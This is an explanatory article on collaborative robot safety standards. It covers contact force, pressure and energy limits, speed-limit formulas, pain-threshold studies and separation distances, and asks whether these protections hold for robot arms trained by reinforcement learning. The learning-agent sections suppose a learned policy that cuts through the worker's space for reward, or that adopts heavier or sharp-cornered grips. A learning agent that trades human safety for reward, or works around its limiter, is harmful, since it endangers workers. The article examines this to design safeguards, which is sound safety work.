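# What collaborative robot safety standards can and cannot teach about the safety of learning agents

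## Collaborative robots, their safety standards and learning agents

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is an industrial robot arm that works close to people without a fence around it. Factories and warehouses use these arms to pack boxes, load machines and hold parts for assembly workers. To protect workers, the arm slows or stops when a person comes near, or it moves so gently that a collision injures nobody. International standards set out how companies should design and check these protections. The standards describe robots that carry out a task program, normally one that an engineer wrote and tested. An arm can now also learn its task by trial and error, and some learning systems keep changing after they start work. It is not obvious how many of the existing protections still work for arms that learn.

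### From the fence to the shared workspace

A conventional industrial robot is strong and fast, and it cannot detect people on its own. Factories therefore kept people away from it with a fence or a light curtain, a row of beams that shuts the robot down when someone breaks one. Franklin (2019), in *How Standards and New Technology Enable Humans and Robots to Work Safely*, recalls that the industry was deeply sceptical when engineers first proposed letting workers share a space with running robots. Attitudes changed as the technology did, and companies now accept that a robot may touch a person, provided the touch causes no pain or injury.

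The word "cobot" originally meant a machine with no power of its own. J. Edward Colgate and Michael Peshkin of Northwestern University invented it in 1996, after General Motors went looking for robot-like equipment safe enough to team with people. The worker pushed the load and the computer only steered it, so the machine could not run into anyone unprompted. Later versions added some power, and the arms that manufacturers sell as cobots today drive themselves. They tend to be light, with force sensors in the joints and rounded or padded surfaces. Because they can move on their own, protecting people now depends partly on sensors and software.

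None of this makes the arm safe in every use. Franklin points out that a small padded arm can badly hurt the person next to it if it swings a welding torch or a razor-sharp metal sheet. A company can also put an ordinary industrial arm to collaborative use if it adds the right safety functions, which reach or keep a safe state when a particular danger threatens. For this reason, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has dropped the term "collaborative robot" from its main robot safety standard. ISO (2025) states in Part 2 of that standard that only the application can be developed and verified as collaborative. The application includes the arm, its gripper, the workpieces, the supporting equipment and the task program.

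Because that definition includes the task program, whoever verifies the application has to verify it with the software that decides how the arm moves. If a learned controller replaces that program, they have to verify the controller as part of the application.

### The documents and who writes them

ISO sorts its machine safety standards into three levels. Type-A standards apply to all machinery, and the basic one is ISO 12100, which covers risk assessment and risk reduction. Type-B standards deal with one aspect of safety across many machines. ISO 13849, for example, defines levels for how reliably a control system carries out a safety function. Type-C standards cover one kind of machine, and they take precedence where they differ from type-A or type-B standards. The type-C standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218.

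The standard has two parts because a robot arm cannot do a job by itself. Part 1 covers the manufacturer of the arm, which ISO (2025) treats as "partly completed machinery". Part 2 covers the integrator, the company that combines the arm with a gripper, a task and a workplace. A factory that assembles the system itself has the integrator's duties. Part 2 also explains that ISO cannot list every danger in advance because similar applications carry different risks depending on their design. For example, a small hot bolt may be a more dangerous payload than a large box of paper tissues.

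American industry published a robot safety standard, R15.06, in 1986. ISO published Part 1 of its own standard in 2006 and Part 2 in 2011, according to ANSI, the American standards institute. Integrators of collaborative applications still had only general requirements. In February 2016 ISO gave them more specific guidance in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, which included a formula for the distance to keep from a person and pain thresholds for different regions of the body.

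The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). It moved most of ISO/TS 15066 into Part 2 and made explicit many requirements that the 2011 edition had only implied. Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few, by Nelson Shea's count in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025). ISO (2016) still lists ISO/TS 15066 as published and due for revision, and *Collaborative Safety*, an entry in the register of the German standards body DIN, lists a successor project on physical contact that began in June 2025.

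Nelson Shea, who chairs the expert group behind the revision, works for the robot maker Universal Robots. Most of the group's 160 members also come from industry, including robot manufacturers, integrators and end users, while some come from testing laboratories and universities. The members know how robots hurt workers, and their employers have to work under the standard they write.

European law sets general safety requirements for machinery. The standards are not themselves law, but following ISO 10218 is one voluntary way to meet those requirements. According to BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2* (2025), the British edition, once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, a machine that complies with it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. Those are the requirements of the 2006 Machinery Directive, but a new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 (Intertek, 2025).

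In the United States, many robot safety guidelines are voluntary, while governments in Europe and Canada increasingly require specific measures, according to *Robot Safety Experts Outline Updates to Key Industrial Safety Standards* (Contreras, 2023). Voluntary standards still have an effect in the United States, because the workplace safety regulator OSHA draws on consensus standards in the technical manual that its inspectors use to evaluate robot systems. The trade association A3 publishes the American adoption of both ISO parts as R15.06-2025. It has added a third part for companies that use robots, because the ISO standards do not address user requirements (Robotics 24/7, *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard*).

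ISO 10218 is also limited to workplaces that exclude the public and where the people near the robot are working adults. It does not cover household, medical or service robots, or the dangers that arise when a robot arm is mounted on a mobile platform.

### Four ways to share a space

In one example, a robot arm packs parts into boxes at a bench. Its moving structure has a mass of 20 kg, and it carries parts of up to 5 kg. A worker stands at the same bench, adds inserts to the boxes and takes the full ones away. ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 have traditionally offered four methods for protecting that worker, and an integrator may combine them.

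With a *monitored stop*, the arm stays still whenever the worker is inside the shared space, and a safety function checks that it is not moving. The arm can resume quickly once the worker leaves. With *hand guiding*, the arm moves in the shared space only while the worker directs it by hand. *Speed and separation monitoring* lets the arm and the worker move at the same time. Sensors track the distance between them, and the arm slows and then stops as the gap closes. *Power and force limiting* allows contact but keeps the force and pressure of any collision below set limits.

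A monitored stop is hardly collaboration in the everyday sense, since the worker and robot never move in the same place at the same time. Accordingly, ISO's 2025 edition now lists monitored standstill among the general safety functions in Part 1 and names only the other three methods as capabilities for collaborative applications.

### The order of risk reduction

A risk assessment determines which of these methods the packing bench needs, and ISO 10218 relies on ISO 12100 for that assessment. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as the moving arm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The designer first defines the limits of the machine, including its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, then identifies the hazards, estimates the risk of each and decides whether that risk needs reducing. After each change made to reduce a risk, the designer checks whether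 it has created new hazards and, if so, repeats the process.

The designer has to try the remedies in a set order:

1. **Inherently safe design.** The designer removes the hazard or shrinks it by changing the machine itself. For the packing arm this could mean a lighter structure, weaker motors, rounded edges, or gaps too wide to trap a hand.
2. **Safeguarding.** Guards and protective devices deal with what design could not remove. A laser scanner that stops the arm when the worker leans in belongs here.
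3. **Information for use.** Warnings, instructions and training cover the risk that still remains. They may not stand in for the earlier steps.

The measures come in this order because properties built into a machine are likely to keep working, while even good safeguards can fail or be defeated and people do not always follow instructions. ISO (2003) gave this reason in an early edition of ISO 12100, and ISO (2025) repeats it almost word for word in a draft revision.

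Two changes in the same draft bear on learning robots. It puts the requirements for control systems under safeguarding, which fits the view that a software speed limit is less dependable than a motor too weak to go faster. It also adds unintended "self-evolving behaviour" of artificial intelligence to the reasons a machine may malfunction. Neither change is in force, and designers work from the 2010 edition until a revision passes. A later, third draft went to ballot in July 2026 (Certifico, *ISO/DIS 12100.3*, 2026).

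### How a robot learns from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an *agent*, by scoring what it does. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, the *state* s, and chooses an *action* a. The situation then changes, and the agent receives a number, the *reward* r, which the designer has defined so that higher means better.

For the packing arm, the state might be the joint angles and speeds plus a camera image of the bench. The action might be a target speed for each joint, which the agent chooses 50 times a second. The reward might be one point for every part that lands correctly in a box, minus a small amount for every second.

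The rule that turns states into actions is the *policy*, which researchers write as π(a | s), the probability of choosing action a in state s. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, and its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts them so as to raise the expected total of future rewards,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The choice of γ has real effects. At 50 steps a second and γ = 0.99, a point that lies six seconds ahead counts for only about 5% of its value, so an arm that needs six seconds to pack a part would have little to learn from. With γ = 0.999 the same point keeps about 74%.

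The agent has to learn which joint speeds are right by trying some, seeing what reward follows, and making the actions that did better than expected more probable. This requires *exploration*, which means trying actions whose results are still uncertain. A common method is to add random noise to the arm's movements. The noise cannot hurt anyone in a simulator, but it could make a real arm hit a person working beside it.

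The reward in this example does not account for the worker. If a path through the worker's side of the bench saves half a second per part, training will favour that path. The designer can subtract points for coming close to a person, but training will still favour the path if the time saved earns more points than the penalty removes. The limits in ISO 10218 are meant to hold however much time the robot could save by exceeding them.

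### One arm, three controllers

The packing arm can run under three kinds of controller. The first is a *fixed program*, in which an engineer has specified the positions the arm visits and the speed of each movement. The integrator can run the whole cycle and observe and measure the arm's movements. These may still vary a little, for instance when the exact grip point depends on a camera image, but the engineer has chosen the range of variation.

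A *frozen policy* is a policy that the company has trained, perhaps in simulation, and then locked. Its parameters no longer change, so the same input produces the same action, or at least the same probability of each action. But the integrator has no readable list of the arm's movements. The arm's path depends on the camera image, and there are far more possible images than anyone could test. An unfamiliar box or a worker's reflective sleeve may produce a movement that nobody has seen before, even though the policy has not changed since it passed the tests.

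An *online learner* keeps adjusting its parameters while it packs, and it may also keep exploring. By March it may take paths that it never took when the integrator tested it in January. Companies use online learners because this continued learning lets them adapt to new parts and improve with practice. Many real systems fall between a frozen policy and an online learner. A company might collect data all week, retrain the policy away from the factory floor and install the new version on Sunday night, so the worker gets a new frozen policy every Monday.

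The 20 kg arm, the 5 kg payload, the motors, the brakes and the bench are the same in all three cases. It therefore makes sense to ask whether each protection works regardless of how the robot decides what to do, or depends on somebody knowing the robot's behaviour in advance.

A risk assessment combines the severity of harm with its probability. Severity depends largely on hardware, because the arm's mass and top speed limit how hard it can hit, whatever software runs it. In the ISO 12100 draft, probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how likely a hazardous event is, and how well a person could avoid or limit the harm. The last two depend heavily on how the robot behaves. A worker who has watched the same movement many times knows when to pull a hand back, and an integrator who has seen every path the arm takes can say with some confidence that any contact will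 be with the worker's forearm, not the face.

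## Limits on contact force and pressure

Power and force limiting lets the packing arm keep moving while the worker's hands are in its way. Under ISO/TS 15066, the arm may press on the worker in an accidental contact only up to the point where it starts to hurt. The integrator calculates the arm's maximum speed from the force that a part of the body can take.

### Free and clamped contact

The harm in a collision depends on how long the contact lasts and whether the body part can move away. During the first half second, which engineers call the *transient* phase, the force rises to a peak as the robot arm runs into the body. If the arm keeps pressing after that, the contact becomes *quasi-static*, meaning the force stays roughly constant. A contact is *free*, or unconstrained, when the body part can recoil, and *clamped*, or constrained, when something behind it holds it in place.

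At the packing bench, the gripper might knock the worker's hand aside in mid-air, in which case the contact ends almost at once. The gripper might also come down on a hand resting on the rim of a box. That hand cannot recoil, so it takes the full impact, and the arm may then keep pressing on it.

ISO/TS 15066 combined these distinctions by defining transient contact as both short and free, and quasi-static contact as both lasting and clamped, as Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) showed in *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment*. Most cobots now stop or back away when they detect a collision, so the hand on the rim of the box may well be clamped only briefly. Neither definition covers that case, and integrators who classify it differently end up with very different speed limits. According to Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety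 Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, the final draft of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 treats clamping and duration separately.

### Limits for each part of the body

ISO/TS 15066 models each body region as a mass on a spring. The table gives some of the standard's values, as listed in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023). The stiffness is the force needed to compress the region by one millimetre, and the effective mass is the mass that a blow to the region has to move.

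| Body region | Effective mass (kg) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Maximum force in lasting contact (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 0.6 | 75 | 140 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 2 | 40 | 160 |
| Face | 4.4 | 75 | 65 |
| Back and shoulders | 40 | 35 | 210 |
| Chest | 40 | 25 | 140 |
| Thighs and knees | 75 | 50 | 220 |

The 140 N limit for the hand is about the weight of a 14 kg load. In the transient phase, this limit doubles to 280 N, and the limit for the back doubles to 420 N. The doubling is consistent with *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, which puts the pain threshold for an impact at about twice the threshold for clamping.

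The standards limit pressure as well as force, because the same force hurts more on a smaller area. A force of 140 N produces an average pressure of about 71 N per square centimetre through a pad 14 mm square, and 560 N per square centimetre through a pad 5 mm square. The arm has to stay within both limits.

Part of this data comes from an experiment with 100 people, described in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022). Researchers pressed a metal block, 14 mm square with rounded edges, against 29 points on each person's body and measured the peak pressure at which the feeling of pressure turned into slight pain. The resulting pressure limits apply to clamping by a small part of the robot that is not sharp. ISO had no such experiment for impacts or for clamping by blunt surfaces, and estimated those limits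 from published literature. Behrens and colleagues call the estimated limits preliminary. The force limits for the hand therefore have weaker support than readers might expect of limits in a standard.

Behrens and colleagues tested 112 people at 28 points on the body to provide better limits. To test clamping, an operator turned a crank that slowly pushed a contact piece into the body, and the subject pressed a switch at the first slight pain to make it spring back. To test impacts, the team swung a pendulum of 6.5 or 16.5 kg at the subject and raised the speed in small steps until a blow hurt. They left out the neck muscle because their doctors feared damage to the nerves near it.

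Men and women had different pain thresholds in some body regions, so the team built a statistical model for calculating a limit that protects a chosen percentage of a mixed workforce. Several other studies tested only men. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) measured 90 Korean men at 15 points on the body, and *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) measured 40 men at 29 points.

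Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues object that a pain threshold does not show how severe the harm would be, which a risk assessment must establish. The threshold does leave a margin before injury, though. In initial tests on arms and legs, Behrens and colleagues found that blunt contact hurt at forces well below those that can injure.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot arm can control its speed more easily than the force of a future collision. ISO/TS 15066 relates that force to the arm's speed with a short calculation. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi, 2023) sets out the calculation step by step.

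Pressing on a spring of stiffness k with force F stores an energy of F²/2k. When two masses meet at relative speed v, the energy available to compress whatever lies between them is ½μv². Here μ is the *reduced mass*, which combines the effective mass of the body part, m_H, with that of the robot, m_R. ISO assumes that all of this energy goes into the body part, so

F²/2k = ½μv², which gives v = F / √(μk)

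where

μ = 1 / (1/m_H + 1/m_R) and m_R = M/2 + m_L.

M is the total mass of the robot's moving parts and m_L is the payload, including the gripper. ISO counts only half of M because the links near the base move less than the gripper does.

The packing arm has 20 kg of moving structure and carries 5 kg, so m_R is 15 kg. For a free hand of 0.6 kg, μ is 0.58 kg. With k = 75 N/mm, or 75,000 N/m, the force reaches 280 N at

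v = 280 / √(0.58 × 75,000) ≈ 1.35 m/s.

If the hand is clamped it cannot recoil, and the usual way to represent this is to make m_H infinite. The reduced mass is then the full 15 kg, and the speed limit drops to

v = 280 / √(15 × 75,000) ≈ 0.26 m/s.

| Hand | Payload | Reduced mass μ | Speed at which the force reaches 280 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 5 kg | 0.58 kg | 1.35 m/s |
| Free | 10 kg | 0.58 kg | 1.34 m/s |
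| Clamped | 5 kg | 15 kg | 0.26 m/s |
| Clamped | 10 kg | 20 kg | 0.23 m/s |

The payload hardly matters for a free hand, because the hand is light and gets knocked away before it absorbs much of the arm's energy. It matters much more for a clamped hand. The back can take more force than a hand, but it is too heavy to be knocked away, so its speed limit is lower than a free hand's, at about 0.68 m/s.

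An integrator who treats the short, clamped contact on the rim of the box as an ordinary transient contact will set the speed limit at 1.35 m/s. One who accounts for the clamping will set it at 0.26 m/s, or at 0.13 m/s if they also apply the 140 N limit for lasting contact.

The speed in the formula is the relative speed of the arm and the worker. If the worker reaches towards the arm at 1 m/s, the arm can move at no more than 0.35 m/s without a free contact exceeding the limit. Thumm and colleagues assume, as most researchers in this area do, that people do not actively move into a painful contact.

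An arm that stops when it detects a collision still needs the speed limit. Thumm and colleagues point out that the stop comes too late to reduce the first peak in force by much. Stopping mainly helps reduce the force that follows, which has to fall below 140 N if the hand stays trapped.

Force limiting can make an arm slow, so some researchers apply it only when somebody is near. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, let a KUKA arm move at up to 1 m/s and slowed it to 0.42 m/s when a camera detected a person nearby.

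### How well the formula predicts real collisions

Benzi and colleagues argue that the formula is usually too strict. Real collisions are partly elastic, so not all of the energy goes into the body. The rule for the robot's mass is also crude, because the mass a person feels depends on the arm's posture and the direction of impact. For one arm made by Franka Emika, the ISO rule gives 5.5 kg, while a calculation from the arm's dynamics gives 2.9 kg. Thumm and colleagues go further and call the ISO rule incorrect, citing earlier work by Kirschner's group.

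For a clamped hand, the formula can underestimate the force, which is a more serious error than slowing the robot unnecessarily. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues drove four commercial cobots into a measuring device that imitates a clamped hand, each at the speed at which the formula predicts 280 N. All four exceeded 280 N in at least one position. The highest force was 427 N, from a Techman TM5 arm moving at only 0.28 m/s. Using the more accurate mass made the prediction worse. The formula then allowed the Franka arm to move faster, and the arm hit with 413 N. The team did not test the speeds calculated for a free hand because they expected forces above the device's 500 N range.

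With the device set to imitate a person's back, most measured forces were lower than the formula predicted. So the formula can err in either direction, and the team advised against using it to estimate the peak force on a hand. The force also depends on the arm's posture. At the same speed, the TM5 hit with 427 N near the middle of its workspace and 292 N further out.

An integrator can measure the forces on the real installation, but this is slow. The team needed about 50 minutes to find a safe speed for one position and one body part, and estimated more than five hours for three contact points and two body parts. The integrator would have to repeat the work after each change to the robot cell. To save time, the team proposes maps that show in advance how hard a given arm hits at each speed.

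Another option is padding, which acts as a second spring between the arm and the hand. If the padding is as soft as the hand, the formula permits about 40% more speed. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) reports that, for padded arms, a version of the formula that includes the padding predicts safe speeds better than the original.

### Sharp edges and energy limits

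The limits so far apply only to blunt contact. ISO advises integrators to keep edges and points away from people, but a packing arm may have to handle sheet metal or circuit boards.

In *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024) studied what such objects do to a hand by dropping weights of 0.5 to 8 kg onto clamped pig toes and chicken legs. The weights ended in a wedge, a sharp corner or a thin metal sheet. In 351 impacts on pig toes, the damage ranged from dents in the skin to broken bones. The team then used the results to choose speeds for a robot arm, which pushed a screwdriver into pig toes at 0.1 m/s and a circuit board into them at 0.2 m/s. Neither broke the skin. However, the arm's posture gave it an effective mass below 2 kg, far less than the packing arm's 15 kg.

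In a second study, *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024) mounted pig feet on a pendulum so that they could swing away, and struck them 720 times with another pendulum. At speeds up to 2 m/s, the sharp corner cut the skin in more than half of the impacts. Below 0.5 m/s it almost never did, except when the foot was mounted on the heavier of two simulated human arms, where it cut the skin in about 17% of impacts.

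How much faster an impact a free hand can take than a clamped one is less clear. Thumm and colleagues cite the pendulum study for the claim that serious skin injuries in free contact occur at 5 to 20 times the impact speed of clamped contact. The study reports only that the masses and speeds that caused injury were more than double those for clamped contact. The energy limits that Thumm and colleagues adopt for sharp objects imply roughly three to six times the speed, depending on the shape. For blunt contact with the packing arm, the ISO formula gives a factor of about five. A free hand can clearly take a faster impact, but a factor of 20 is too uncertain to plan on.

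In *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) added 1,080 glancing impacts and converted the results of all three studies into energy. Glancing impacts needed more than twice as much energy as head-on impacts to cause injury, so the team recommends that integrators assume a head-on collision.

The team argues for limiting energy because a robot can calculate its kinetic energy from its mass and speed, whereas calculating the force of a collision also requires information about what it will hit. But injury depends on how concentrated the energy is, so an energy limit still applies only to objects of a similar shape. There are also reasons to treat the present numbers as provisional. Heat treatment at the slaughterhouse toughens pig skin, dead tissue does not show bruises clearly, and the limits mark the point below which only about 5% of the observed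 injuries occurred.

A controller can enforce an energy limit directly. Benzi and colleagues use an *energy tank*, a software variable that starts at a fixed amount of energy. The controller subtracts the energy that the motors put into the motion and adds back what they recover when braking. When the tank runs low, the controller scales down the force that the motors may apply. In free motion, the arm's kinetic energy therefore cannot exceed the starting amount, even without an accurate model of the arm.

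Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi instead make the arm respond to a push as a lighter arm would, which raises the speed that the ISO formula permits. Both groups' results come from simulation. Thumm and colleagues also use energy limits, in a safety shield that checks each movement before the arm carries it out.

### Is 0.25 m/s always safe?

According to Thumm and colleagues, the final draft of the 2025 standard includes a reduced-speed mode that treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. Integrators would find it much easier to use this one low speed for every application. But Thumm and colleagues object that a heavy robot can exceed the force limits at that speed and that a sharp tool can injure someone.

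The packing arm shows the objection about mass is sound. At 0.25 m/s with a 5 kg payload, the formula gives 265 N on a clamped hand, just under the limit of 280 N. With a 10 kg payload, it gives 306 N. Measured forces may be higher. The TM5 arm produced 427 N at 0.28 m/s, so if force rises in proportion to speed, it would produce about 380 N at 0.25 m/s.

The pig experiments show that injury from sharp objects depends on whether the foot is clamped. Impacts at 0.25 m/s mostly left no visible injury when the foot could swing away, but that speed was easily enough to cut the skin when it could not.

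ISO does not tell integrators to rely on speed alone. Kirschner and colleagues note in their study of edged objects that an earlier draft of the revision also required integrators to measure force and pressure. A speed of 0.25 m/s is a reasonable starting point for a light, blunt arm, but the integrator still has to check it.

### Does the protection carry over to a robot that learns?

There is a simple argument that limits on contact force and pressure protect the worker whatever the policy has learned. A collision injures through force, pressure and energy, which do not depend on how the software chose the movement. A limiter outside the policy can hold the arm below the speed at which a collision becomes dangerous.

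The premise about physics is true for a given posture and load, but the posture can vary. With a fixed program, the integrator can find the few places where the arm might trap a hand and measure the force there. A learned policy may reach the same box in many different postures, and the TM5 measurements suggest that some of them could be much worse than others. The integrator then has to set the speed for the worst posture the arm can take, which also slows it in every other posture.

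The premise about the limiter also holds, as long as the policy cannot influence the limiter. The limiter takes the joint speeds that the policy commands, calculates how fast each part of the arm would move, including the elbow, and scales the command down if any part would exceed 0.26 m/s. It does this whether the command came from an engineer's program, a frozen policy or an online learner's exploration. A penalty in the reward does not guarantee that the arm stays within the limit. But if the limiter relies on a payload value that the policy reports, the policy can affect the limit and the premise fails.

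The argument also depends on the unstated premise that someone set the limit for the collision that actually happens. The 0.26 m/s limit is for a blunt 5 kg payload, and nothing in the limiter makes it correct for a different payload.

Suppose the packing arm is an online learner. After some weeks it learns to lift two parts at once, which earns more reward per trip. The payload is now 10 kg. The arm still stays within its speed limit of 0.26 m/s, but by the formula it would hit a clamped hand with about 323 N, roughly 15% over the force limit. The correct speed limit would be 0.23 m/s.

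A sharper object makes a much larger difference. Suppose instead that the arm learns to pick up a metal bracket by its flat end, leaving a corner pointing forwards. At 0.26 m/s the arm carries about 0.52 J of kinetic energy. For a clamped hand, Thumm and colleagues list a limit of 0.49 J for blunt contact and only 0.02 J for a sharp corner. To stay below 0.02 J, the packing arm would have to slow to about 0.05 m/s. For a free hand, their limit of 0.375 J for the corner would allow about 0.22 m/s, while the formula for blunt contact permits 1.35 m/s. These speeds are rough because the experiments used masses of no more than 9 kg, but the gap between sharp and blunt contact is far too large to be explained by that.

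A conventional robot can also end up with the wrong payload, but an engineer normally has to decide to change the part or the grip, and that decision is a signal to repeat the risk assessment. A frozen policy may grip an unfamiliar object in a way that nobody tested. An online learner may start using a new grip routinely without anyone having decided on it.

The agent can also change the type of contact. An integrator might allow a speed well above 0.26 m/s because the programmed path stays clear of every surface that could trap a hand. If a learned policy takes a shorter path close to the side of a box, the limit for a clamped hand applies and the arm is moving too fast. In the pendulum study, Kirschner and colleagues suggest keeping robots away from such places with physical barriers or "virtual walls" (boundaries in the control software). If these are outside the policy, they also constrain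 a learning robot.

The changed payload calls for similar measures. A gripper that cannot lift more than 5 kg prevents the double load, as does a weight check that stops the arm before it carries anything heavier. Sharpness is harder to control because it depends on which edge sticks out, and no single measurement captures it. The integrator can keep sharp objects out of the arm's reach or deliver them in blunt holders. Otherwise the arm has to move slowly enough to be safe with the worst object it could pick up, and at 0.05 m/s the packing arm would take ten seconds to move half a metre.

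## Keeping speed and distance from people

Under speed and separation monitoring, the arm can work at full speed while nobody is near, but it must stop before a worker can reach it. The worker never touches a moving part, so the part's sharpness matters much less. The integrator has to calculate how much distance the arm needs to stop in time.

### The protective separation distance

ISO calls this room the *protective separation distance*. It is the shortest distance that ISO permits between a person and any moving part of the robot system that could hurt them. The formula for it is now in a binding annex of ISO 10218-2, according to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. The formula adds up six lengths:

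S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is the distance the person covers while the system reacts and the arm brakes.
- S_r is the distance the arm covers while the system reacts, before the brakes take effect.
- S_s is the arm's braking distance.
- C is the intrusion distance, meaning how far a hand or foot can get into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d is the possible error in the person's measured position.
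- Z_r is the possible error in the arm's position.

Suppose the packing arm moves at 1.0 m/s. The system takes 0.1 s to react, and the arm then needs 0.3 s and 0.15 m to stop. The worker walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. The last three terms add up to 0.20 m. The table compares this arm with one that moves at 1.5 m/s and needs 0.5 s to stop.

| Term | Arm at 1.0 m/s | Arm at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's travel, S_h | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 m |
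| Arm's travel before braking, S_r | 0.10 m | 0.15 m |
| Braking distance, S_s | 0.15 m | 0.38 m |
| Allowances, C + Z_d + Z_r | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Protective separation distance | 1.09 m | 1.69 m |

The worker's walking makes up more than half of the total in both cases. The faster arm travels about 0.28 m further before it stops. It also takes 0.2 s longer to stop, and in that time the worker can walk another 0.32 m.

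The speed, stopping time and braking distance used to calculate a separation distance all have to come from the same stop. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives a separation distance of 0.236 m, before allowances, for a robot that moves at 5 m/s, reacts in 4 ms and stops in 0.1 s. That figure includes a braking distance of 0.05 m, but a robot that brakes evenly from 5 m/s to rest in 0.1 s travels 0.25 m, which raises the total to about 0.44 m.

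### From distance to permitted speed

A scanner with a fixed field works with one distance, calculated for the arm's top speed. A system that measures the distance continuously can turn the formula round and calculate how fast the arm may move at the present distance S. If the arm brakes evenly with deceleration a, it needs v/a seconds and v²/2a metres to stop from speed v. With A for the three allowances together and T_r for the reaction time, the arm has enough room if

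v_h(T_r + v/a) + vT_r + v²/2a + A ≤ S

The highest speed that meets this condition is

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT_r)² + 2a(S − A)) − aT_r − v_h

*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (Tonola, Faroni and colleagues, 2025) uses this equation to limit a robot's speed towards a person. The packing arm stops from 1.0 m/s in 0.3 s, so its deceleration is 3.33 m/s².

| Distance to the worker | Highest permitted speed |
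|---|---|
| 0.36 m | 0 |
| 0.50 m | 0.23 m/s |
| 0.75 m | 0.58 m/s |
| 1.00 m | 0.90 m/s |
| 1.09 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 1.50 m | 1.43 m/s |

The packing worker stands at the same bench as the arm and often comes within half a metre of it, where separation monitoring makes the arm move very slowly or stop. Force limiting works better at close range because its speed limit doesn't depend on distance. For a blunt 5 kg payload and a clamped hand, that limit is 0.26 m/s, which is faster than separation monitoring allows when the worker is closer than about 0.52 m. An integrator can therefore use separation monitoring to slow the arm to 0.26 m/s as the worker approaches, then use force limiting to hold it at that speed.

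Svarny and colleagues combined the two methods on their KUKA arm. In the version that finished the task fastest, the arm slowed when any tracked part of the person's upper body came near and stopped only for the head. They chose the reduced speed of 0.42 m/s by calculating the effect of a blow to the chest. ISO's force formula would allow their arm only about 0.30 m/s for a clamped hand, so the combination also needs a layout in which the arm cannot trap a hand.

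### Where the inputs come from

The assumed human speeds, 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand and 1.6 m/s for a walking person, come from ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, now in its third edition (ISO, *Safety of machinery*, 2024). *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, by the safety equipment maker Pilz, explains the figures. If the higher speed gives a distance of more than 0.5 m, the integrator may recalculate with the lower speed but must still keep at least 0.5 m. The packing arm would need 1.25 m at 2.0 m/s, so the integrator can use 1.6 m/s instead, which gives 1.09 m.

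For a worker standing at the bench, the reaching speed is more realistic. Using it reduces the arm's permitted speed at a distance of 0.5 m from 0.23 to 0.14 m/s. A system that measures the worker's actual speed could use that instead, and for a motionless worker the required distance would shrink from 1.09 m to 0.45 m. But the calculation still has to allow for the worker starting to move during the 0.4 s that the arm needs to stop.

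ISO describes its speeds as proven in practical experience. They don't account for people who run, jump or fall, and they apply only to people aged 14 and over.

The stopping time can be measured or calculated. Pilz explains that anyone measuring it on a new machine has to use the highest of ten results. The calculation adds up the response time of the safety devices, the time the machine takes to stop and a tolerance. Either result is valid only for the load and posture it assumes. At a given joint speed, the brake at the arm's base needs four times as much torque to stop a part held 1 m away as to stop the same part held 0.5 m away in the same time. The integrator therefore has to test with the heaviest payload and longest reach the application allows.

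Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 edition requires the instruction handbook for such an application to give its stopping distances. Part 1 of the standard lists safety functions that limit stopping time and stopping distance. Methods for testing a complete separation system are less settled. StandICT.eu, a European standards project, lists an American technical report on the subject as still under development.

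The allowances depend mainly on the sensor. Manufacturers certify a safety scanner by showing that it detects a test piece of a stated size anywhere in its field. The scanner does not have to recognise a person, because it treats any object of that size as one. This causes some unnecessary stops, but unusual clothing or posture cannot make the scanner misclassify a person. Certified cameras that track people have begun to reach the market since an international specification for stereo cameras appeared in 2022, according to *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026).

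### How much production time the distance costs

In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) studied two working factory cells where a laser scanner slowed the robot when somebody entered an outer field and stopped it when they entered an inner one. A large inner field lets the robot move fast, but passers-by keep triggering it. If the field is more than a metre deep, it stops the robot for many people who are not working with it. A smaller field causes fewer stops, but the robot must move more slowly or brake harder.

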